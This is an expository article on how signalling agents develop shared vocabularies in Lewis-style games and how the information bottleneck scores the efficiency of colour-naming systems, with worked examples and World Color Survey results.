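# Emergent communication among learning agents and the information-bottleneck limit on efficient vocabularies

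## How signalling agents come to share words

Emergent communication is the study of how agents that start without a common language come to share one. The agents may be people, animals, computer programs or idealised players in a mathematical model. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists study them mostly through small games in which one agent knows something, another has to act on it, and they can communicate only through signals that have no meaning of their own. The basic question is whether the agents can settle on a shared vocabulary, which maps what they want to convey to words. A harder question is whether that vocabulary will be a good one. To judge this, researchers use the information bottleneck, a measure from the theory of data compression that gives the greatest accuracy a vocabulary of a given complexity can have.

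### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis set out the standard model, the signalling game, in his 1969 book *Convention*. A speaker sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A listener, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. If the act suits the state, both earn a reward, and otherwise neither does. *The Evolution of Vagueness* (O'Connor, 2013) gives the example of a child who notices the temperature and calls out a word to her father, who then fetches either coats or fans from the garage. Any two noises would work, as long as each means the same thing to father and child.

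The smallest signalling game has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, with a reward of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. A speaker who does not randomise has four possible strategies. Two use a different signal for each state, and two send the same signal in both. The listener also has four, which Franke lists in *Signal meaning*. Of the sixteen pairings, two are perfect codes, in which the listener always chooses the right act, and two always fail because the listener reads the signals the wrong way round. The other twelve succeed half the time, which is no better than guessing.

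Lewis called the perfect codes signalling systems, and thought that a signal in such a system could be said to mean either the state in which the speaker sends it or the act it prompts. Freeborn (2025) works out in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* that each signal then carries one bit of information, exactly enough to identify one of two states.

Outcomes other than perfect codes can also be stable. Suppose the speaker always sends signal A and the listener always takes act 1. The signal conveys nothing, yet neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the speaker starts to distinguish the states, the listener still takes act 1, and a listener who starts to pay attention still receives only A. Game theorists call any outcome in which neither player can gain by changing alone a Nash equilibrium, and they call it a pooling equilibrium when one signal covers every state.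 Clever players who could talk beforehand would agree on a code, so the interesting case is players who cannot.

### Learning from reward and learning by imitation

Very simple learners can come to share words. In one model, the speaker has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal, and the listener has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. In each round the speaker draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it, and the listener draws a ball from the urn for that signal and takes the act on it. Both put their balls back, and each adds another ball of the same kind only if the round was a success. The chance of choosing an option is therefore proportional to the reward it has earned so far, a rule known as Roth-Erev or Herrnstein reinforcement learning.

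Suppose that state 1 comes up first, the speaker draws signal A and the listener draws act 1. The speaker's chance of sending A in state 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the listener's chance of answering A with act 1. The pair will now succeed in state 1 with probability 11/18, or about 61%. In state 2 their chance of success falls from 1/2 to 5/12, or about 42%, because the listener is now more likely to choose act 1 on hearing A. But the same bias begins to separate the two signals. In state 2, signal B still works half the time and signal A only a third of the time, so B will tend to collect more balls there.

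Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that in this smallest game the process always ends well. With probability 1 the success rate tends to 100%, and the players arrive at each of the two perfect codes half the time. The proof follows the make-up of the speaker's urns. Let x(1,A) be the share of all the speaker's balls that are A-balls in the urn for state 1, define the other three shares likewise, and let

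Q = x(1,A) · x(2,B) − x(1,B) · x(2,A).

Q is zero when the speaker's choice of signal doesn't depend on the state. The urns then have no average tendency to move in any direction, so play could settle at pooling. But if Q is even slightly above or below zero, the next round moves it further from zero on average. Random draws eventually move Q away from zero, and this drift then carries the players to one code or the other.

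Agents can also learn by imitation. They copy what others in their population do, more often when it succeeds. Unlike an urn learner, which relies on its own record of successes, an imitator can adopt a strategy it has never tried. Imitation is usually modelled with the replicator dynamic from evolutionary biology, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues review how this dynamic behaves in Lewis's game. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture of strategies leads to a perfect code, which agrees with the result for urn learning.

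### Where learning gets stuck

That result is a special case. Suppose first that the two states are not equally likely. If one occurs 90% of the time, a listener who always chooses the act for that state is right 90% of the time without any signal, so communication can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Huttegger and colleagues report that a whole region of starting points then leads to populations in which listeners always choose the act for the likelier state. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, adds that evolution ends in pooling more often as the probabilities become more unequal.

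Adding more states also causes trouble, even when they are equally likely. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example with three states, three signals and three acts. The speaker uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The listener guesses between acts 1 and 2 on hearing signal 1, and takes act 3 on hearing signal 2 or 3. The pair always succeeds in state 3 and succeeds half the time in the other two, for an average of 2/3. If the speaker alone switches to a separate signal for each state, success in states 1 and 3 is unchanged, but state 2 now always fails because the listener takes signal 2 to mean state 3. The average drops to 1/2. The original arrangement is called partial pooling. One signal covers two states while two signals cover the third, and neither player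 can improve this alone. Every signal is already in use, so a few innovators have no spare one with which to start a better system.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, explain why urn learners always reach a perfect code with two states and two signals but can fall short with three of each. The paper links a state and a signal if the learners keep using them together forever. When the states are equally likely, these links always form separate groups, each containing either a single state with one or more synonyms or a single signal covering one or more states. Every pattern of this kind has some chance of being the final one. If there are as many signals as states, the long-run success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. With two states and two signals, the only pattern that includes every state and signal has two groups,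 which is a perfect code. With three of each, the pattern in Barrett and Zollman's example has two groups, so its success rate is 2/3. Hu and colleagues also show a code stuck at 80% of the best possible efficiency, and remark that most common languages have flaws of this sort.

Barrett and Zollman ran each game a thousand times, for a million rounds per run, and counted a run as a failure if the success rate was still below 80% at the end. Urn learners failed in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. No run with eight states ended with a success rate below one half, whereas guessing would succeed one time in eight. Reward learning therefore nearly always produces some communication, but quite often the vocabulary is mediocre.

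Agents can get stuck on poor strategies partly because their urns never empty. Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020) note in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* that each new round matters less as rewards accumulate, so agents who have settled on a poor strategy are very unlikely to find a better one. Learning rules that discard some of the past do better. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls for a success and removed one for a failure, the share of eight-state runs that ended in the top band of success rates rose from 40.6% to 88.8%.

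Other changes to the rule can remove the problem, at least in theory. In Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, the speaker considers the signals one at a time, in a fixed order, and uses each signal's past successes to judge whether it fits the present state. A signal already established for one state is then unlikely to be used for another. Shearer proves that this rule always reaches a perfect code, for any number of states and any probabilities. The speaker may also stay silent when no signal seems to fit, which Lewis's game strictly does not allow.

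When agents learn by imitation, the size of the population matters. Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, studied finite populations whose members usually copy the most successful agent and occasionally change strategy at random. As the random changes become rarer, such a population spends almost all its time agreeing on one efficient code, although the code it agrees on changes over time. The replicator dynamic, which assumes an infinite population and no random changes, can stay stuck permanently without reaching an efficient code. The finite-population result applies to the very long run and gives no estimate of how long a population takes to escape.

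### Fewer words than states

So far, every state could in principle have its own signal. In real vocabularies, a speaker has to use one word for many states, because there are far more temperatures, for example, than words for temperature. What determines which states share a word?

Lewis's original signalling game gives players no reason to group similar states under one signal. With four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and two signals, the listener can get at most one state right per signal. The best success rate is therefore 1/2, and the players reach it as easily by grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 as by grouping neighbours. In 2007 the linguist Gerhard Jäger proposed a variant that gives them a reason to group neighbours, the similarity-maximising (sim-max) game. Players earn full reward for an exact match and less the further the listener's act is from the true state. O'Connor gives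 the example of someone painting a mural who asks for a blue crayon. Several blues will do, teal is tolerable and yellow is useless. *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games* (Franke and Correia, 2016) defines the game as typically having many fewer signals than states.

Partial reward for near misses favours categories made of neighbouring states. Suppose a perfect match earns 1 and each step away from it lowers the reward by 1/3. If the speaker groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the players can average 5/6. If the speaker groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, they can average at most 2/3. Many of the bad equilibria therefore disappear. For the ordinary game with four states and two signals, O'Connor counts 55 equilibria in which neither player randomises, against 16 or 24 in the version with partial reward, depending on how steeply the reward falls.

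O'Connor's *Evolving Perceptual Categories* describes the best vocabularies in these games geometrically. Each signal has a typical interpretation, the point in the space of states that the listener picks on hearing it, and the speaker gives each state the signal whose interpretation lies nearest. This divides the space into cells around a set of central points, a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation. The cells are always convex, so if two states fall under a word, everything on the straight line between them does too. When all states are equally likely, the best cells are also close to equal in size. Jäger showed that the fully stable outcomes under the replicator dynamic have this form, although Elliott Wagner later found some exceptions, which become less likely as the number of states grows. O'Connor cautions that two states are similar in the model only in that the same acts work well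 in both, so the categories follow what is useful, which need not match any other likeness between the things themselves.

O'Connor found that urn learners could develop successful signalling in these games with hundreds of states. In one example with ten states and two signals, a perfect match earns a reward of 5. If the state is 5, the speaker sends signal 1 and the listener takes act 6, the near miss earns 4.61. The speaker then adds 4.61 balls for signal 1 to the urn for state 5, which raises the chance of using that signal there from 1/2 to 0.85. O'Connor also tried learners who generalise by adding smaller amounts to the urns for neighbouring states, in this case 2.79 balls for states 4 and 6 and 0.62 for states 3 and 7. Their words end up with blurred edges, because every success near a boundary also reinforces the same word for states on the other side. Blurred words earn slightly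 less than sharp ones in the long run, but the generalising learners did better with many states, few signals and little time, because they learned faster.

High reward in a sim-max game does not guarantee an efficient vocabulary. In *Agent-based imitation dynamics can yield efficiently compressed population-level vocabularies*, Imel, Futrell and colleagues (2026) point out that learning in such games follows local payoffs and does not explicitly optimise the balance between accuracy and complexity, which is roughly the number of bits the words use. Whether payoffs produce efficient vocabularies anyway has to be tested in a domain where the distances between states are known and human vocabularies have been recorded.

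### Colour as a test case

Researchers have used colour more than any other domain. Colours vary continuously, every language has far fewer common colour words than there are colours people can distinguish, and the World Color Survey (WCS) is an unusually good dataset. Kay and Cook recount its history in *World Color Survey*. In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay argued, from 20 languages, that colour words everywhere draw on a common stock of categories. Critics objected that the sample was small, that the speakers all knew English and lived around San Francisco, and that most of the languages were written. To answer these objections, WCS fieldworkers, starting in the late 1970s, showed 330 coloured chips one at a time to speakers of 110 unwritten languages, 24 per language on average, and asked them to name each chip.

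The chips cover 40 hues at 8 levels of lightness, plus 10 neutral shades from black to white. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, needed distances between the chips, and the original colour chart does not give these distances. They therefore placed the chips in a space called CIELAB, where the straight-line distance between two colours approximates how different they look to a person. One axis of the space is lightness. The other two form a plane in which the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation.

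Kay and Regier used these distances to test whether colour words in different languages fall in similar places. They found the centre of each word's range and measured how tightly the centres clustered across languages. They then made a thousand scrambled versions of the data, each time rotating every language's words around the hue circle by a random amount. The real data clustered more tightly than any of them. Human colour vocabularies therefore vary only within limits, which gives a pattern to compare simulated vocabularies with. Jäger's later analysis of the WCS, which Kay and Cook cite, found that the categories tend to be convex in colour space, much as the sim-max game predicts.

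CIELAB also offers a way to model uncertainty about what a speaker has seen. *Efficient human-like semantic representations* (2018) treats the meaning of a chip as a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the chip's position in the space, wide enough to reflect the limits of human colour perception. Neighbouring chips therefore have overlapping meanings, so confusing them is a smaller error than confusing red with green.

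Simulations of colour naming predate this work on efficiency. In 2005 Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme had artificial agents develop colour categories, and names for them, by playing language games. In 2010 Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues gave their agents the human just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in colour that people can detect. According to Kay and Cook, the resulting vocabularies matched the WCS well. These simulations dealt with how agents come to agree and whether the resulting vocabularies resemble human ones, but they did not measure whether a different vocabulary of the same complexity could have conveyed more about colour.

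## How the information bottleneck measures a vocabulary

If a language had a single colour word, speakers would never have to choose between words, but listeners would learn nothing about which colour a speaker had in mind. If it had a separate word for each of the 330 colour chips in the World Color Survey, speakers could be as precise as their eyesight allows, but they would need a very large vocabulary. Actual colour vocabularies fall between these extremes, but so do many useless ones, such as one that groups pale pink with dark green. Telling good compromises from bad ones requires measuring both how complex a vocabulary is and how much it conveys. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication and data compression, measures both in bits.

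### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all values X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

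Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

It is the same in both directions, and it is zero if X and Y are independent, as signals and states are under pooling.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

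D[p‖q] = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow p with a code designed for q. For example, if a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, a code that assumes it is fair uses 0.28 extra bits per toss. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, and swapping p and q usually changes its value. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is the divergence between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.

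### A speaker, a word and an ideal listener

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used these quantities to score vocabularies. In their model, a speaker tries to convey a belief about the state of the world. This belief is the meaning m, a probability distribution m(u) over the possible states u. The communicative need p(m) is how often each meaning comes up. The speaker picks a word w with probability q(w|m). These probabilities, called the encoder, fully define the vocabulary in the model. The listener always receives the word the speaker picked.

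The listener then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. The probability that the speaker had meaning m in mind, given the word w, is

q(m|w) = q(w|m) p(m) / q(w), where q(w) = Σ p(m) q(w|m).

The listener averages the possible meanings, weighted by these probabilities, to arrive at an interpretation of the word:

m̂_w(u) = Σ q(m|w) m(u)

Unlike the listener in a signalling game, this one takes no action and earns no reward, and simply ends up with a belief.

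The complexity of the vocabulary is the information that words carry about meanings:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

A vocabulary's complexity is roughly the number of bits that speakers need to encode what they mean, and it is zero if they use one word for everything. Earlier work by Terry Regier, Charles Kemp and Paul Kay instead counted the major colour words in a language, and the two measures can give different results. If speakers choose at random between two perfect synonyms, the vocabulary has an extra word but the same complexity, because the choice reveals nothing about the meaning. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, list this among the measure's unusual properties. A learner still has to memorise both synonyms, so complexity in this sense is a poor guide to how hard a vocabulary is to learn.

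Accuracy is the information that words carry about the world, I(W;U). It may seem odd that this number, which mentions neither the speaker's belief nor the listener's, should measure how well they understand each other. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let m₀(u) be the listener's belief before hearing any word, which is the average of all meanings weighted by need. For any meaning, word and state,

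log₂ [m(u) / m₀(u)] = log₂ [m(u) / m̂_w(u)] + log₂ [m̂_w(u) / m₀(u)].

Now average each term over the meanings, words and states that come up in conversation. The left-hand side becomes I(M;U), the information that speakers' beliefs carry about the world. The first term on the right becomes the average of D[m‖m̂_w], the gap between what the speaker believes and what the listener comes to believe, which information theorists call the expected distortion. In the last term, averaging m(u) over the meanings behind a word gives m̂_w(u), so the term becomes the average of D[m̂_w‖m₀], and this equals I(W;U). Rearranging gives

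I(W;U) = I(M;U) − E[D(M‖M̂)].

The vocabulary does not affect I(M;U), so raising accuracy is the same as reducing distortion. No listener can do better than the Bayesian one, because a listener who interpreted w as some other distribution r would add D[m̂_w‖r] to the average distortion for that word, and a divergence is never negative.

Accuracy has two upper limits. Words depend on the world only through speakers' beliefs, so they cannot carry more information about the world than those beliefs do. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, attributes this limit to the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information. By the same theorem, accuracy cannot exceed complexity.

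### The bound and how to compute it

Greater accuracy usually requires greater complexity. The information bottleneck combines the two into one number, which an efficient vocabulary makes as small as possible:

F_β = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The trade-off parameter β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. At β = 2, a change to the vocabulary is an improvement if it adds less than two bits of complexity for each bit of accuracy gained. If β is 1 or less, nothing improves on a single word, because accuracy cannot exceed complexity and so F cannot fall below zero. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) also describes the opposite limit, in which every meaning gets its own word as β grows towards infinity. Plotting accuracy against complexity for the best vocabulary at each β gives the information-bottleneck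 bound. No vocabulary can lie above this curve, whose slope at each point is 1/β.

The formula comes from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), a paper about compression in general. It starts from rate-distortion theory, which finds the shortest code for a given amount of error but requires someone to decide first what counts as an error. With recorded speech, for example, nobody knows exactly which features of the sound matter to a listener. Tishby and colleagues proposed choosing a second variable, such as the transcript, about which the code must preserve information. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words. The code is a bottleneck through which the information about the second variable has to pass. The Kullback-Leibler divergence then follows from the mathematics as the measure of error, so nobody has to choose one.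 In the model of vocabularies, words are the code, meanings are what the speaker compresses, and the state of the world is the second variable.

Tishby and colleagues also proved that the best vocabulary at a given β must satisfy three equations at once. In the notation used here, with divergences in bits, they are

q(w|m) = q(w) · 2^(−β D[m‖m̂_w]) / Z(m)

q(w) = Σ p(m) q(w|m)

m̂_w(u) = Σ q(m|w) m(u)

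where Z(m) is whatever number makes the probabilities for meaning m add up to 1. The last two equations are the definitions already given. Under the first, speakers favour words that are common and words whose interpretation is close to what they believe, and closeness counts for more as β rises. At any finite β, two words with similar interpretations will share the meanings that lie between them. Efficient vocabularies can therefore have blurred boundaries, whereas the earlier approach of counting words always favoured sharp ones.

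Each unknown in these equations depends on the others, so one solves them iteratively. One starts with a guess at the encoder, works out how common each word is and how the listener interprets it, puts the results into the first equation to get a new encoder, and repeats. Tishby and colleagues proved that this process converges, but could not guarantee that it finds the best vocabulary. According to *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020), it reaches only a stationary point, where small changes to the vocabulary no longer affect F. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) likewise notes that some solutions of the equations fall short of the bound. A useless vocabulary whose speakers choose words without regard to meaning solves them at every β.

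Researchers reduce this risk by solving the problem for a long series of β values, starting each search from the previous solution. Zaslavsky and colleagues allowed 330 words, one for each chip, and began at β = 8,192, where every chip has its own word. They then lowered β through 1,500 values to 1, where a single category remains. Words merge as β falls, and the solutions trace the bound from its complex end to its simple end. This gives a very good numerical estimate of the bound, but there is no proof that it is exact.

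### A vocabulary for four states

The bound can be worked out by hand for a world of four equally likely states that form two pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The pairs could be two shades of red and two of blue. A speaker's belief puts probability 0.8 on the true state and 0.2 on its partner, so speakers sometimes confuse the two reds but never take red for blue. The state has an entropy of 2 bits, and a speaker's belief leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. I(M;U), the highest accuracy any vocabulary can reach, is therefore 1.28 bits.

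Suppose speakers use one word for each pair. The two words are equally common and speakers choose between them without randomness, so complexity is 1 bit. A listener who hears the word for red gives each of the two reds a probability of 1/2. This reduces the listener's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so accuracy is also 1 bit. Accuracy cannot exceed complexity, so this vocabulary lies on the bound.

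If one word instead covers states 1 and 3 and the other covers states 2 and 4, complexity is still 1 bit. A listener who hears the first word assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 to the four states. These have an entropy of 1.72 bits, so accuracy is only 0.28 bits. The two vocabularies have equal complexity because, as Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out, complexity depends only on how often speakers use each word when each meaning always gets the same word. Which meanings share a word affects only accuracy.

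Four words, one for each state, convey the speaker's belief exactly, with a complexity of 2 bits and an accuracy of 1.28 bits. Going from two words, one per pair of states, to four adds 1 bit of complexity and 0.28 bits of accuracy, so four words do better only if β is greater than 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | F at β = 2 | F at β = 3 | F at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
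| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word per pair | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Two words that cut across the pairs | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.28 | −0.56 | −1.83 | −3.11 |
| Four words, with the partner's word 23% of the time | 1.23 | 1.08 | −0.93 | −2.01 | −3.09 |

The last row of the table shows an intermediate option, in which speakers have four words but sometimes use the word for the partner state. If they use it half the time, the two words for a pair are synonyms, equivalent to one word per pair. If they never use it, they have the strict four-word vocabulary. Starting from synonyms, a slight preference for the right word adds a little complexity and 0.36 times as much accuracy. The factor is 0.6² = 0.36 because the two beliefs in a pair differ by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and both quantities grow with the square of the difference. The preference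 is therefore worthwhile as soon as β exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.8, well before strict four-word naming overtakes two words.

At β = 3 the best speakers use the partner's word 23% of the time, which is consistent with the first of the three equations. With that vocabulary, the speaker's belief is 0.59 bits closer to the interpretation of the right word than to that of the partner's word. The right word should therefore be 2^(3 × 0.59), or about 3.4, times as likely as the partner's, which matches 77% against 23%. At β = 4 the best speakers use the partner's word about 5% of the time, and F is −3.17, lower than for any vocabulary in the table. Their use of the partner's word falls to zero only as β goes to infinity, so strict four-word naming is never the best choice at a finite β.

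The bound rises in a straight line from zero complexity and accuracy to 1 bit of each, because distinguishing red from blue gains a full bit of accuracy per bit of complexity. It then bends sharply and flattens out towards a complexity of 2 bits and an accuracy of 1.28. As β falls from a high value, the words within each pair become less distinct, until they are interchangeable at a β of about 2.8. One word per pair is then best until β reaches 1, where even distinguishing red from blue is no longer worth the added complexity. Tishby and colleagues call such changes phase transitions, by analogy with physics, and there are many more of them with 330 colour chips.

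The example also shows how a search can miss a better vocabulary. If the repeated calculation starts at β = 2 with the two words that cut across the pairs, speakers use their original word for each state only 84% of the time after one round. The share keeps falling until both words are equally likely for every state. F improves from 0.44 to 0, and the search stops there unless a rounding error disturbs the symmetry. One word per pair would have given a better value, −1.

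### Scores for distance and likeness

Efficiency loss, written ε, measures how far a vocabulary falls short of the bound. If F*_β is the lowest possible value of F at a given β, then

ε = min over β of (F_β[q] − F*_β) / β.

Dividing by β converts the shortfall into bits of accuracy. Because the bound is concave, ε equals the vertical gap between the vocabulary and the curve, which is the accuracy speakers give up at their level of complexity. The vocabulary that cuts across the pairs has an accuracy of 0.28 where 1 was possible, so its ε is 0.72. Every β from 1 to 2.8 gives this minimum, so β may not be unique even when the vocabulary is known perfectly. In their 2018 colour study, Zaslavsky and colleagues chose β by minimising the difference before dividing, which can make ε slightly larger. They also compared each language with the optimal vocabulary of equal complexity, and the average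 ε was the same to two decimal places.

*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) uses a different score, called Inef. With complexity on one axis and accuracy on the other, Inef is the straight-line distance from a vocabulary to the nearest optimal vocabulary with β of at least 1. For the vocabulary that cuts across the pairs, the nearest optimum has a complexity and an accuracy of 0.64 each, which gives an Inef of 0.51. Inef is the shortest distance to an optimum and the vertical gap is one of the distances considered, so Inef is never larger than ε, but knowing one score gives little information about the other.

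Neither score shows whether two vocabularies divide up the world in the same way. For that, Zaslavsky and colleagues devised generalised normalised information distance, or gNID. Imagine a speaker of each language naming the same meaning independently, with words W₁ and W₂. Imagine also a second speaker of each language, with words W₁′ and W₂′. Then

gNID = 1 − I(W₁;W₂) / max{I(W₁;W₁′), I(W₂;W₂′)}.

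The gNID between two vocabularies is 0 if they are the same apart from the sounds of the words, and 1 if a word in one reveals nothing about the word in the other. The vocabulary with one word per pair has a gNID of 1 with the vocabulary whose two words cut across the pairs, and 0.5 with the four-word vocabulary. The one-word-per-pair and four-word vocabularies are both optimal at some β, which is infinite for the four-word vocabulary. Two vocabularies can therefore lie on the bound without closely resembling each other.

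gNID includes a comparison between two speakers of the same language because naming varies. An older measure, normalised information distance, divides by the entropy of the words instead, which works if every speaker always uses the same word for the same state. It would put the vocabulary that is best at β = 3 at a distance of 0.47 from itself, since two of its speakers often choose different words for the same state. gNID correctly gives 0. In theory gNID can be negative, but Zaslavsky and colleagues never found this when they compared languages with optimal vocabularies.

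### What a score depends on

All of these calculations assume an ideal listener. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), which applies the framework to words for relatives, states this condition explicitly. The score therefore describes only how speakers use words. Speakers with one word per pair get an accuracy of 1 even if their actual listeners always swap the two words' meanings. Imel and colleagues, whose simulated listeners are far from ideal at first, still score with the ideal Bayesian listener so that they can compare the results with the bound. The success of the simulated conversations has to be measured separately.

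The researcher also has to supply the communicative need, and rarely has direct evidence of it. The simplest choice is to treat all meanings as equally common. Zaslavsky and colleagues instead inferred need from the naming data. For each language they found the distribution of need under which its words carry the most information about the colour chips, then averaged these distributions over languages. The average has an entropy of 7.4 bits, against 8.4 for a uniform distribution over 330 chips, so it is moderately uneven. Because this method estimates need from the same languages it evaluates, they also repeatedly estimated need from four fifths of the languages and scored the remaining fifth. They tried a third distribution as well, based on how often colours appear on objects in photographs. All three distributions treat need as the same in every culture, which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik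 regard as a major open problem for work of this kind.

Finally, the researcher must decide how uncertain speakers are about what they see. For colour, Zaslavsky and colleagues used CIELAB and gave each belief a variance of 64, which corresponds to a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. Most other domains have no standard perceptual space. To study words for household containers, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues built the beliefs from an experiment in which 65 Dutch speakers sorted pictures of containers into piles (*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, 2019). They acknowledged that this stand-in for perception still needed validation.

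These choices can completely change a vocabulary's score. If speakers in the four-state world saw every state perfectly, the two words that cut across the pairs would have an accuracy of 1 and an ε of 0, because state 1 would be no more like state 2 than like state 3. The same would happen if the noise stayed as it was but speakers only needed to talk about states 1 and 4. In both cases, ε would drop from 0.72 to 0 without any change to the words.

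With real data the effect is smaller but still substantial. In the colour study, the average ε for human languages is 0.18 with the inferred need and 0.24 with a uniform one, and the average gNID rises from 0.18 to 0.39. Raising the variance of the beliefs from 64 to 500, a value used in earlier studies, increases the average ε to 0.26 and the best-fitting β from 1.03 to 1.77. Lowering the variance to 36 reduces ε to 0.13 but makes gNID slightly worse. Studies with different needs or different noise score vocabularies against different bounds, so their scores are not comparable. Chaabouni and colleagues, for example, use a uniform need and Inef, so their figures cannot be compared with these.

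### What the bound does not determine

The framework does not specify where on the curve a vocabulary should be. Chaabouni and colleagues stress that a language with one word for everything and a language with a different word for every colour are both perfectly efficient, and that no known language is like either. Actual colour vocabularies lie in a short stretch near the simple end. Researchers describe a language's position by the β that fits it best, but they calculate this value from the vocabulary itself, so it does not explain why speakers reached that particular compromise.

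Accuracy also differs from usefulness, because it counts all information about the state, while the players of a signalling game are rewarded only for acting correctly. Suppose that in the four-state world one act suits states 1 and 3 and another suits states 2 and 4. A vocabulary whose two words cut across the pairs then lets the listener choose correctly 80% of the time, while one word per pair allows only 50%, the same as guessing. The less efficient vocabulary is therefore much better for this task. Agents that learn from reward will approach the bound only if the rewards in their game favour the same distinctions that increase accuracy.

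The bound does not describe the process by which a vocabulary becomes efficient. Researchers find it with an iterative calculation, and nobody suggests that speakers carry this out. Imel and colleagues point out that agents who learn from success have an obvious reason to become more accurate but no equally obvious reason to keep complexity low. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik similarly note that most work on efficient vocabularies shows that languages look optimised but leaves open what optimised them. Reward, imitation and the need for each generation to learn the words anew are all candidates, and any of them could produce the same ε.

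## Measurements of human and randomly generated vocabularies

The information-bottleneck bound would be an odd target for simulated agents if human vocabularies fell far short of it. Researchers make three claims, from simplest to most ambitious: human vocabularies lie near the bound, they lie nearer to it than comparable vocabularies that nobody speaks, and optimal vocabularies resemble human ones, with words that cover roughly the same things. Each claim needs its own evidence. A vocabulary may lie near the bound only because most sensible vocabularies do, and a vocabulary very near the bound may still look unlike the optimal one.

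### Colour words in 111 languages

The largest body of evidence concerns colour. In 2018, Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the 110 languages of the World Color Survey and American English, for which Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown had collected names for the same chips. The encoder's probability of using a word for a chip was the share of speakers who used that word. If 18 of 24 speakers call a chip by one word and 6 by another, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The score therefore describes an average speaker, and disagreement between speakers counts as imprecise naming. Fifteen of the survey's languages had too few responses for some chips, so the researchers left them out of the averages.

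When need was inferred from the naming data, the average efficiency loss was 0.18 bits and the average best-fitting β was 1.03. The best-fitting β is 1.018 for Iwam, a language of Papua New Guinea, and 1.085 for English. Since the slope of the bound is 1/β, one more bit of complexity would add 0.98 bits of accuracy at Iwam's position and 0.92 at that of English. Languages thus lie on the steep part of the curve, which is almost straight there, so a tiny change in β moves the optimum a long way along it. The same narrow range of β includes Ejagam, spoken in Nigeria and Cameroon, with three main colour words, and English, with eleven. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, which re-implemented the model, also found the WCS languages close to the bound at low values of β.

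Whether 0.18 bits is a small loss depends on the language. The WCS languages range in complexity from 0.84 to 2.65 bits, according to *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023). Because accuracy cannot exceed complexity, a loss of 0.18 bits is at least 7% of the attainable accuracy for the most complex language and at least 21% for the simplest. Judging whether a language is near the bound therefore requires something to compare its loss with.

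### Rotated languages and random categories

Researchers usually compare real vocabularies with invented ones. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) sets out the reasoning: if real systems consistently achieve better trade-offs than counterfactual ones, pressure for efficient communication has shaped them. The result depends heavily on which counterfactuals researchers choose. Vocabularies that assign chips to words at random convey almost nothing, so outperforming them is weak evidence of such pressure. Zaslavsky and colleagues instead built alternatives that keep some of the structure of a real vocabulary.

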